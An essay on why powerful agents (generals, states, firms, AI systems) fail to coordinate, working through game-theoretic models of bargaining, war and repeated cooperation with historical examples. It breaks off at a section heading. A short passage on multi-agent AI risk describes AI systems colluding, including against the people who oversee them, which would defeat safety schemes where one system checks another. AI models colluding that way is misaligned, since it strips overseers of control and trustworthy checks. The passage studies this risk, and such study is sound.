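# Why powerful agents fail to coordinate, and whether this limits what they can do together

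## What it means for powerful agents to coordinate, and to fail

Coordination means agreeing on a joint course of action and keeping to it. Some people, firms, states and AI systems are strong enough that they could dominate everyone else if they coordinated, but they often fail to. They want different things, and no higher authority enforces their promises to one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of why such groups break up or never form. It is less clear whether this limits them permanently. Division may do the group great harm without necessarily protecting anyone outside it.

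Late in 43 BC, after the murder of Julius Caesar, three commanders, Mark Antony, Lepidus and Octavian, took joint control of the Roman state for a term of five years. Each had an army, and each could hope to rule alone one day. The Greek historian Appian, in *The Civil Wars*, writes that they partitioned the empire "as though it had been their private property" and soon quarrelled, "as was natural". Octavian pushed Lepidus out in 36 BC, defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC and ruled alone as Augustus.

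Antony and Octavian distrusted each other from the start. In 43 BC they came to settle their differences on a small river islet near Mutina, in northern Italy, with five legions each. In Appian's account, they stationed the legions opposite each other and went on to the bridges with 300 men apiece, while Lepidus searched the islet and shook his cloak to signal that they could come. Yet the deal held, and within about a year the three had published a death list of perhaps 300 names and destroyed the army of Caesar's assassins at Philippi, in Macedonia. The rivalry between Antony and Octavian offered no protection until years later, too late for anyone who had relied on it in 43 BC.

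### Two games

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An agreement that nobody enforces has to be at least this stable, or someone will break it. This is a fairly weak requirement because it rules out only the gains a member could make by acting alone. Two of three generals might still profit by turning on the third together. An equilibrium can also be bad for the players.

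The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another possible outcome. Suppose two generals have each promised to disband part of their army. Each can cooperate by disbanding the troops or defect by keeping them. The numbers show how much each general values the result, with general A's value first.

| | B disbands | B keeps troops |
|---|---|---|
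| **A disbands** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps troops** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disbands its troops, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2 by disbanding them. If B keeps its troops, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by disbanding them. Keeping the troops is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both keep their troops and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by disbanding. This outcome, mutual defection, is the only Nash equilibrium, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

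The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Mutual defection therefore does not depend on stupidity or misunderstanding, and greater intelligence alone does not prevent it in a single round. Real players may behave differently when they meet many times. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time. Nash replied that this showed nothing about what would be rational in a single round.

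The stag hunt is a milder problem. In Rousseau's story, hunters can take a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them could run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) gives each hunter a payoff of 4 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunters may therefore fail to cooperate because they lack confidence in each other, even though neither has a motive to cheat. If the other hunter stays with probability *p*, waiting for the stag is worth 4*p* on average, which beats a certain 3 only when *p* is above three quarters.

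In larger groups, each member must be more confident that the others will cooperate. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. The hunters' payoffs help explain why. If the hunt fails when anyone leaves, and each hunter stays or goes independently, then in a group of three each must believe that every other hunter is about 87% likely to stay. In a group of ten, the figure is about 97%.

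Small changes in circumstances can turn one game into another. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) describes two men in a rowing boat who want to cross a lake for a hot dinner. If they sit one behind the other with a set of oars each, each will row regardless of what the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, the game becomes a stag hunt, because the boat goes in circles unless both row.

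The Roman alliance seems to have changed in much the same way. In 43 BC Caesar's assassins had a large army in the east, and none of the three commanders could be confident of beating it alone, so each did best by staying in the alliance as long as the others did. After that army was defeated at Philippi, their situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each man could gain by taking the others' provinces and had reason to fear their armies.

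Skyrms is fairly pessimistic about a group switching from hunting hare to hunting stag. Where everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter does badly and nobody imitates him, so the group keeps hunting hare. Random mistakes do not help much. In the models Skyrms reviews, a population that makes occasional errors spends almost all its time hunting hare. The switch is more likely if agents can learn whom to deal with, because stag hunters then find one another and prosper, and the rest may copy them. A handful of powerful agents is a small enough group to sort itself this way, although generals who need allies with armies may have few to choose from.

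### Three ways to fail

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued that states that want to cooperate on arms, trade or the environment almost always face two problems in sequence. They have to agree on one of many possible deals, and then they have to enforce it. He objected to the practice of classifying each international problem by the two-player game it resembles.

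Some groups never reach an agreement. In what Fearon calls a bargaining problem, several workable deals would leave every party better off than no deal, but the parties rank those deals differently. Each can hold out for its favourite and may bluff about the least it would accept. Three generals might all prefer partition to war and still fight over who gets Gaul. The bargaining model of war tries to explain how that can happen.

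Other groups reach an agreement, and then a member breaks it. In 37 BC Octavian was short of ships for a war in Sicily. Antony agreed to provide 120, and Octavian promised some 20,000 soldiers in exchange. After winning the war, Octavian offered back about half the ships and 2,000 men. He no longer needed Antony's fleet, and no court could hold him to the original terms.

A third kind of failure is free riding, in which each member leaves the work to the others. It can happen even when there is no deal to break. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which players put money into a common pot that is multiplied and then split equally among everyone. Suppose ten players have 10 coins each and the pot triples. If all of them give everything, each ends with 30 coins, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. But a single player who gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends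 with 37, because each coin put in returns only 0.3 of a coin to the person who gave it. This is the prisoner's dilemma with more players, and it is the starting point of Mancur Olson's theory of why large groups do so little to advance their shared interests.

Sometimes a job needs only one or two volunteers. For example, three generals may all want a provincial rebellion put down, but each would prefer that another general's legions take the losses. In a small group whose members can predict one another, the right number may volunteer, but if they have to guess what the others will do, nobody might.

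These failures need different remedies, which can interfere with each other. Better information about what each side would accept helps a group reach a deal, while keeping the deal usually takes monitoring and some penalty for cheating. Fearon shows that penalties are effective when the sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, but that this expectation also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. A group may therefore take a very long time to reach a deal even if its members would keep almost any deal they made.

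### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the failures of groups of AI systems by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation among them is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents who want the same thing. To illustrate it, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers built the clash into the training and used old models, so the result is more useful as an illustration of miscoordination than as a measure of how common it is.

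Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that the agents could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits and a lake fished empty by its users. Failed bargaining, broken promises and free riding can all cause such conflict.

Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually secret and harmful to others. In the textbook case, a group of firms agrees to keep prices high. This is a failure only from the customers' point of view. For the firms it is a success, and quite a difficult one, because they have to agree on a price and stop one another from undercutting it. Anyone trying to make powerful agents better at cooperating has to account for collusion, since agents use the same skills to maintain a peace treaty as to fix prices.

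The division also bears on whether failures to coordinate will last. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They make no such prediction for conflict and collusion, where greater capability could make the results worse. Agents can learn to correct misunderstandings, but they may still want incompatible things even when they understand each other perfectly.

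### When division is a real limit

Whether coordination limits a powerful group depends on whether the group can form, whether it lasts, and whether its breakdown helps outsiders. One answer may suggest a limit when another does not. Rome's three commanders formed their alliance even though they distrusted each other enough to bring legions and have the islet searched before they met. The alliance lasted some seven years with three members and a little longer with two. That is short for an institution, but a coalition only has to last until its work is done, and this one lasted more than long enough to kill several hundred political opponents.

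The quarrels did most outsiders little good. When Antony's brother rose against Octavian in 41 BC, the town of Perusia was caught between them, and Octavian sacked it and massacred its councillors. The final break between Octavian and Antony left Octavian as sole ruler and did not restore the republic. Sextus Pompey, who held Sicily with a fleet, did gain for a while. He dealt with both sides and in 39 BC won a treaty that confirmed his hold on several provinces. Antony probably valued him as a counterweight to Octavian. But Sextus had ships to bargain with, unlike the councillors of Perusia, and even he had lost Sicily by the end of 36 BC.

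Simple arithmetic shows why a divided group may still dominate. Suppose three generals each have a strength of 3 and the larger force always wins.

- If everyone else musters a strength of 2, any one of the generals can dominate them. Division among the generals decides only who does the ruling.
- If the outsiders have 5, any two generals are enough, and a single defection saves nobody. At Philippi Antony and Octavian did the fighting while Lepidus stayed in Italy.
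- If the outsiders have 8, the generals need all three armies, and one who stays at home protects everyone.

Only in the last case does their power depend on all three uniting. Even there, the sum assumes that the outsiders act as one. They must also coordinate, which is often harder for them because there are more of them and they have more trouble meeting. So the strong agents' coordination has to be compared with that of the people they threaten. The sum also leaves out the damage that strong agents do to bystanders while fighting each other, which can make a failed alliance bad for everybody.

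Researchers in several fields study coordination between powerful agents, but they don't all want it to succeed. Scholars of war ask why states miss bargains that would spare both sides the fighting, and they want fewer of these failures. Students of autocracy ask when a ruler's inner circle turns on him, which may bring freedom or just another ruler. Economists and lawyers who work on cartels generally want agreements between rival firms to collapse. Researchers who study groups of AI systems have reason to want coordination to succeed in some cases and fail in others. They would like AI agents that act for different people to avoid needless conflict. But Hammond and colleagues point out that many of the promising methods for making AI safe, including some in which one system checks another's work, rely on those systems not cooperating against the people in charge.

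## Why agents fight when a better deal exists

When a war ends, somebody holds the land, throne or money that the two sides fought over. If they had agreed on that outcome beforehand, they would have avoided the losses of the war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. He accepted that many wars happen because leaders misjudge those losses or leave other people to bear them, but he asked whether two sides that reasoned well, each acting as a single agent, might still fight.

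### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70, which is called the bargaining range.

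More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a better deal exists whenever fighting costs anything. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B would still do better accepting a share of 10 than fighting.

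In the example, A expects to gain 50 from fighting and B expects to gain 30, but dividing the prize is still better for both. Expected gains on both sides therefore don't explain a war, though people often cite them as the reason. This result assumes that the prize can be divided finely and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Dislike of risk widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

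The range also reflects only the interests of A and B. Fearon mentions that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. Such a bargain could suit both princes and still be a disaster for the people who lived there.

### Private information and bluffing

Suppose A does not know how much a war would hurt B. B may be tough and lose 10 by fighting, as before, or it may be weak and lose 30. A tough B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 30, while a weak B will settle for 10. A can therefore demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 90, which only a weak B will accept. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, demanding 90 gets it 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average. That is more than the certain 70, so A makes the larger demand and runs a 30% risk of war. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) works through a similar case in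 *Lecture 7* and stresses that A has made no mistake, because it knowingly took the risk to get better terms.

A tough B would want to tell A that it is tough, but a weak B would say the same, because passing for tough would raise its share from 10 to 30. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim. In Fearon's model, announcements that B can make without putting anything at risk do not change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a weak B would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops or having its leaders risk their standing at home by vowing not to back down. These steps also make it harder for B to retreat, and they can cause the war it hoped to avoid.

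In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but it sounded like the bluff the Germans had been expecting.

The sides may also disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60, and a prize of 100 cannot satisfy both. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better military intelligence, thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians refused because they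 thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could hardly correct them, because they had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and explaining how it planned to attack would have ruined the plan.

Fearon is cautious about how much hidden information explains disagreements over relative strength. Rational leaders who met unexpectedly hard bargaining should conclude that the other side was stronger than they had thought, but he did not know of one clear case in which leaders reasoned this way. Overconfidence may therefore explain more of these disagreements than hidden information does.

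Fighting can reveal strength that a side could not prove by talking. To apply Slantchev's explanation to the example, suppose a weak B loses 5 in each battle and a tough B loses only 1, and A will not improve its offer until B has fought for a while. A weak B that held out could raise its share by 20, but four battles would cancel that gain. A tough B would lose only 4 in the same battles and come out well ahead. Once B has fought that long, A has good reason to think B is tough and to settle. If wars work like this, they should be short, and most wars between states are. Slantchev gives a median length of under six months.

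The information account explains civil wars much less well. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, and it is hard to believe that enemies need a decade to learn each other's strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that the account gives an odd reading of 1939. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure of Hitler's aims and chose to fight once they understood them, whereas the information account implies that they would have satisfied him once they knew what he wanted. Powell grants that Hitler's doubts about Britain may have affected the timing. But by the summer of 1940 Hitler could see that Britain was standing firm, and he attacked it for that reason.

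Private information can also block deals between people who aren't considering fighting. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) for a buyer and a seller who each know only what the good is worth to themselves and can't be sure that the buyer values it more. If both take part freely and nobody subsidises them, no procedure can bring about every sale that would benefit both, because each can gain by misstating their value. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best procedure loses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25.

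The theorem does not directly apply to the example of A and B, who both know that a better deal exists. A fixed 60-40 split would be better than war for A and for either kind of B, but war remains possible because A can do better on average by gambling on 90. Fearon cites the theorem for a looser point, that hidden information is probably more dangerous when the bargaining range is narrow.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

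If a prize really can go only to one side or the other, there may be no division inside the bargaining range. For example, a dispute over who should have the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war. The throne could not be split between two candidates, and nobody seems to have proposed that they take turns holding it.

Fearon accepted that disputes over indivisible things could cause war but doubted that this mattered much. One side can usually compensate the other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or with a concession on something else. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Slantchev adds that leaders sometimes have a reason to declare a thing indivisible. If the declaration is believable, the other side has to give way or fight. When both sides make the same declaration about the same city,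 neither can easily back down.

Powell went further and argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. Suppose the prize of 100 is a crown, and war is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. If they draw lots instead, with a 60% chance for A, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, and could still expect 50 from war if it is A, or 30 if it is B. The lottery therefore prevents war only if somebody can make the loser accept the result.

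This is a commitment problem because both sides prefer the deal today, but both know that one of them will have a reason to break it later. Powell's logic seems right, although he assumes that a lottery is an acceptable way to settle the dispute. People who hold a city sacred may refuse to draw lots for it at any odds, even if the result would be enforced.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to try. Repeated encounters do not solve this problem, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate later.

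In the basic example, suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if it attacks first and falls to 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to keep the peace and B needs at least 45, but there is only 100 to divide. No division can hold when the advantage of attacking first (here 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30) is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war (here 0.20). Both would still prefer a peaceful split if each could rely on the other not to attack.

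Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages of this size alone explain many wars. European leaders in 1914 greatly overvalued attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage would still narrow the bargaining range, making it more likely that a bluff or misjudgement leads to war.

### When power shifts

Commitment problems also arise when one side is growing stronger. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and both sides value the two days equally. The winner of a war today gets both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting on either day. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow.

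If the declining side fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 today, the value of the entire prize. A war tomorrow would give it an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rising side will offer it only 0.2 if the rising side sets tomorrow's terms, as it does in Fearon's model. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side, so it fights today for the expected 1.3.

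A war today is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the rising side. Both sides would do better than war if the rising side could hand over today's prize and bind itself to pay 0.4 tomorrow. It would keep 0.6, and the declining side would get 1.4. But tomorrow the rising side will have no reason to pay more than 0.2. If the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.5, it could secure 0.4 by threatening to fight. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to it, and the deal would hold.

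The answer depends partly on who sets tomorrow's terms. Powell derives a stricter condition, under which war follows even if the declining side bargains as well as it can. Suppose the rising side accepts tomorrow only what it could get by fighting, which is the least it will ever take, and concedes the rest. The table shows the most that the declining side can then get from peace over both days. A war today is worth 1.3 to the declining side in every row.

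| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow | Peace, if the rising side sets tomorrow's terms | Peace, if the declining side sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A fall to 0.3 leads to war only if the rising side has the upper hand in tomorrow's bargaining, while a fall to 0.1 leads to war either way. In Powell's general rule, war is certain when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the bottom row, the value of fighting to the rising side grows by 0.3, from 0.5 today to 0.8 tomorrow, while peace saves only 0.2.

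Large, fast shifts in relative power can therefore break deals even between agents who are rational and know everything about each other. Speed matters because the rising side can compensate its rival only with what it has today. If its power grows slowly, it can do so a little at a time. The declining side may fight even if it expects no later attack. In the example, it fights to avoid a future peace on poor terms.

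Fearon thinks this helps explain why German leaders were willing to run such risks in 1914. They expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Russian leaders might have promised to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to the promise. He does not think this alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia.

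A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Such demands need not lead to war if the weaker side can give ground in small steps that each change the balance only a little. Powell explains that the danger comes from places like a mountain pass, where control of one point can abruptly change each side's chances of winning a war.

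Sometimes the rising side can avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. This could keep the peace between the powers, but whoever owned the land lost it.

Powell finds a similar problem inside a state. Suppose winning a war would make the faction in power more likely to stay there. Peace would leave more for the factions to share, and the opposition might promise to treat the current rulers generously if it took over. But it would have little reason to keep that promise once in office, so the rulers may prefer a larger share of what is left after a war.

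### Why these wars often end in settlements

Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, raised a problem for commitment explanations of long wars, including some of his own. If enemies fight because no deal between them would last, they should keep fighting until one of them wins or until something external, such as a foreign guarantor, makes a deal enforceable. Yet long wars often end in negotiated settlements, and the fighters often seem to have learned something during the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, found that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. Fearon estimates that perhaps a third of civil wars end in settlements.

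His own answer combines hidden information with the inability to commit. A government faces rebels who may be weak or strong, and it would like to find out which by making a poor offer that only weak rebels would take. But rebels who accept it reveal that they are weak, and nothing then stops the government from cutting the offer. Weak rebels therefore refuse as well, and the government learns nothing from the refusal. It can learn by fighting instead. In the model, any round of fighting may destroy weak rebels but not strong ones. The longer the rebels survive, the surer the government becomes that they are strong, until it makes an offer that either kind would accept.

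Leventoğlu and Slantchev show that fighting can also end because it destroys so much that a surprise attack is no longer worth making. In a small example built on their model, each side has 5 units of resources, and every battle destroys 1 unit on each side. A side that breaks a truce by surprise has a 30% chance of destroying its opponent and taking everything left after the battle. If the attack fails, both sides make peace with what they still have. Breaking the truce is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 on average, and keeping it is worth 5, so a truce will not hold. After one battle, each side has 4 units. Breaking a truce is now worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.9, which is less than 4, so the truce holds. The two sides therefore fight one wasteful battle and then settle, even though they knew from the start that this would happen.

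The case depends on surprise attacks, and it does not explain how fighting could solve the problem of a rival whose economy is growing faster. Slantchev admitted in 2005 that he had no good answer to that, because defeated countries tend to recover quickly and war does little to their long-term growth. Shifting power therefore explains how some wars begin better than it explains how they end.

### The cost of an armed peace

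Sides that do not trust each other usually have to pay for weapons to keep the peace, a cost that the simple version of Fearon's puzzle leaves out. Slantchev points out that this cost can decide whether they fight. In the two-day example, suppose the declining side can buy defences today that keep its chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5 instead of 0.3. Peace is then worth 1.4 minus the price of the defences, and war is still worth 1.3. If the price is above 0.1, the declining side fights, even though it could have prevented the shift in power. Slantchev sees this kind of motive in Mao's decision to enter the Korean War in 1950. With American forces on its border, China would have had to stay permanently ready for war when it badly needed to recover from its civil war.

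Powell shows that the cost of arms can lead to war even when the balance of power is steady. Suppose two sides spend 30% of their joint income every year on deterring each other, while a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. Armed peace leaves them 70% to share, but the winner of a war could disarm and enjoy 80%. If both sides care enough about the future, at least one of them does better by attacking. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government", though the country kept paying for deterrence and did not attack.

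Both sides would do better still if they disarmed together and shared the savings, but they would face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two generals who promised to disband their troops.

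## When repeated dealings hold a group together

If the two generals deal with each other only once, each gains by breaking the promise to disband. A group without a higher authority can still get joint work done if one member gains enough to bear the whole burden. Otherwise, it has to rely on its members meeting again, so that a member who cheats today is worse off later.

### Group size and the largest member

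Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a shared interest do not necessarily act on it, contrary to a common assumption. Free riding is worst in a large group, where each member's share of the benefit is tiny, and it happens even when everyone agrees on the goal. Olson thought large groups would act only if somebody forced members to contribute or gave them a separate reward for doing so.

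In a small group, one member may gain enough from a joint good to provide it alone. By Olson's rule, a member will do this if its share of the group's benefit is larger than the good's cost divided by the group's total benefit. If a fort costs 20 and is worth 100 to the whole group, any member who gets more than a fifth of the benefit would rather build it alone than go without.

Even then the group usually gets too little. Suppose generals A, B and C share a frontier, and each legion posted there costs 11. The first legion is worth 30 to the group, the second 24, the third 18, the fourth 12 and the fifth 6, so the group would do best to post four. A owns half the land behind the frontier, B and C own a quarter each, and they benefit in proportion. A gets 15 from the first legion and 12 from the second but only 9 from the third, so it stops at two. B and C would each get at most 7.5 from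 a legion, so they post none. A therefore pays 22 for a benefit of 27 and gains 5, while B and C each gain 13.5 without paying anything.

Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it helped explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of alliances like NATO. Equal shares can leave the group worse off. If A, B and C each owned a third of the land, the first legion would be worth only 10 to each, so nobody would post any.

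A handful of powerful agents may therefore manage well if one of them is much larger than the rest. The result is harder to predict among equals. If one member of a small group stops contributing, the others notice and may stop too. Olson thought the fear of this might or might not keep everyone contributing, and knew of no general answer.

The group's goal also matters. Allies who guard a frontier usually welcome another member, who shares the cost and takes little away from the rest. Firms that keep a price high would rather have fewer rivals, because each sale by one firm is a sale lost to another. Yet they usually need every remaining firm to take part, since a single outsider could expand and take their customers. Any firm can then refuse to join unless it gets a larger share. Olson saw the same difficulty in a rule that nobody pays unless everybody pays. The rule stops free riding because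 it makes every contribution decisive, but this also lets any member demand concessions by threatening not to pay.

Powerful agents can face both situations in turn, as Rome's three commanders did before and after Philippi.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose the two generals play the earlier game every year. Each values next year's result at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. δ is lower for a general who is impatient or who doubts that the alliance will last. A general who cares about next year 95% as much as this year, but thinks the alliance has only a 50% chance of lasting that long, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

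Let both generals follow a simple rule: disband troops every year until the other cheats, then keep troops forever. A general who cheats gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1, and from the next year on gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1 every year. Today those losses are worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings no gain if this is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least 1/2, so the general with a δ of 0.475 would cheat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that the change at the threshold can be abrupt. In their version of the game, which has the same threshold, players with a δ below 1/2 defect in every round, and at exactly 1/2 permanent cooperation becomes possible.

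A general gains more from cheating if it takes longer to discover. Suppose a general can cheat for *k* rounds before the other responds, so that *k* is 1 in the case above. The gain of 1 lasts for *k* rounds and is worth (1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ), while the later losses are worth only δ^*k*/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if δ^*k* is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.8, cooperation survives a lag of three rounds, because 0.8³ is 0.512, but not a lag of four, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Meeting more often doesn't help if cheating still takes as many years to discover.

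American and Soviet arms talks show the effect of such a lag. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in because it expected them to spy. The limited test ban of 1963 avoided the problem by covering nuclear tests that each side could easily detect from outside and answer with tests of its own. Spy satellites later made it possible to bargain over missiles as well. Fearon uses these cases in his 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement, but he thinks poor monitoring was not the main obstacle in the 1950s.

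Retaliation cannot deter a first betrayal that the victim would not survive, as with the two gunslingers. Fearon sees the same problem when factions try to share power after a civil war, because one of them may seize the state and eliminate the others in a single move.

### Many stable outcomes

The folk theorem, a central result about repeated games, applies far beyond the example of the generals. If players are patient enough and can see what the others do, any feasible average result can be stable as long as it gives every player more than the worst that the others could force on it. Some unusual games with three or more players are exceptions. In the generals' game, a player can always get 1 by keeping its troops, so any feasible result that gives both players more than 1 on average can be stable.

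Many of these results are unfair. Suppose A openly keeps its troops every third year and B disbands every year, on the understanding that any other cheating ends the arrangement for good. Over three years A gets 2, 2 and 3, while B gets 2, 2 and 0, or about 1.33 a year. That is still more than the 1 a year B would get after a breakdown, and if δ is at least about 0.83, B does best to accept the arrangement. Mutual defection is also stable at any value of δ, as it is in a single round.

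The theorem therefore shows that self-interest need not prevent cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation. Each player still has to settle on one of these outcomes and believe that the others have chosen the same one.

### Who bears the cost of punishment

Permanent punishment also hurts the general who carries it out, who gets 1 a year instead of 2. Once one general has cheated, both would gain by forgetting it and starting again. But if both expect to renegotiate, the threat no longer deters cheating.

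One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After cheating, a general must disband alone for one year while the other keeps its troops, and then both go back to cooperating. The cheat gets 0 that year and the victim gets 3, so the victim has no reason to let the cheat off. The cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 a year later, so a δ of 1/2 is still enough to deter cheating. It is also enough to make the cheat accept the punishment, since refusing gains 1 now but delays the punishment by a year, when the cheat loses 2.

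With three or more members, punishment itself becomes a joint good, and each member would prefer to leave the burden to another. Fudenberg and Maskin propose threatening anyone who fails to punish with punishment in turn, and rewarding those who do their part. Each threat depends on the next one in the chain. This works in the mathematics, but it would be hard for real allies to follow because they would have to agree on who cheated first and who was only retaliating.

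### Mistakes and poor information

Honest partners can sometimes appear to have cheated. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance that both generals receive a false report of cheating, and that real cheating is always detected. If a report ends cooperation forever, an honest alliance will last 20 years on average. With δ at 0.9, it is worth the equivalent of 1.69 a year to each general, compared with 2 if there were no false reports. If they instead withhold their troops for two years after a report and then resume cooperating, the alliance is worth about 1.92 a year and neither gains by cheating. One year of punishment would not be enough to deter cheating. Some forgiveness is therefore useful, but the generals will still spend some years punishing each other when neither has done anything wrong.

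The problem gets worse as groups grow, though group size need not matter if everyone sees everything. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, shows that the δ needed for cooperation then depends only on what each member gains by cheating and loses afterwards. This is an important qualification to Olson, but Wolitzky considers perfect information an extreme assumption for a large group.

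Suppose the members see only whether anybody defected, and each defects by accident 1% of the time. At least one accident then occurs in about 3% of rounds in a group of three, and in about 95% of rounds in a group of 300. Members of the larger group can therefore learn almost nothing about whether someone cheated on purpose. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that when individuals make such errors, the information needed to support cooperation at a given level of patience (δ) grows in proportion to the number of players. Punishing the whole group for one member's apparent cheating, as a price war does, requires patience that rises exponentially with group size.

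Large groups that do cooperate usually monitor and punish their members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples include the federation that controls over 90% of Canada's maple syrup, which monitors the sales of more than 7,000 producers and can have syrup impounded. Because the government backs the federation, it is weak evidence about groups that have to enforce their own rules.

A handful of powerful agents should have much less trouble telling who did what, but they may still struggle to establish cooperation. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) found that in a laboratory test with a repeated game of this kind, 50.3% of players in pairs cooperated at the start, compared with only 3.5% in groups of four, although the cost of cooperating was the same.

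### When the end is in sight

If the generals know that their alliance will end after ten years, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because nothing comes after it. Both will cheat in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Fearon gives this argument little weight because it depends on everyone knowing the exact date and being sure that the others reason this way. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss models in which a player has a small chance of being the sort who cooperates until somebody cheats. A player who isn't that sort then gains from seeming to be, and may cooperate until near the end. But they also prove that other kinds of assumed irrationality can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows, including very unequal ones. Allies can often see that they will stop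 needing each other one day, but not knowing exactly when probably helps them.

### A longer future makes deals harder to strike

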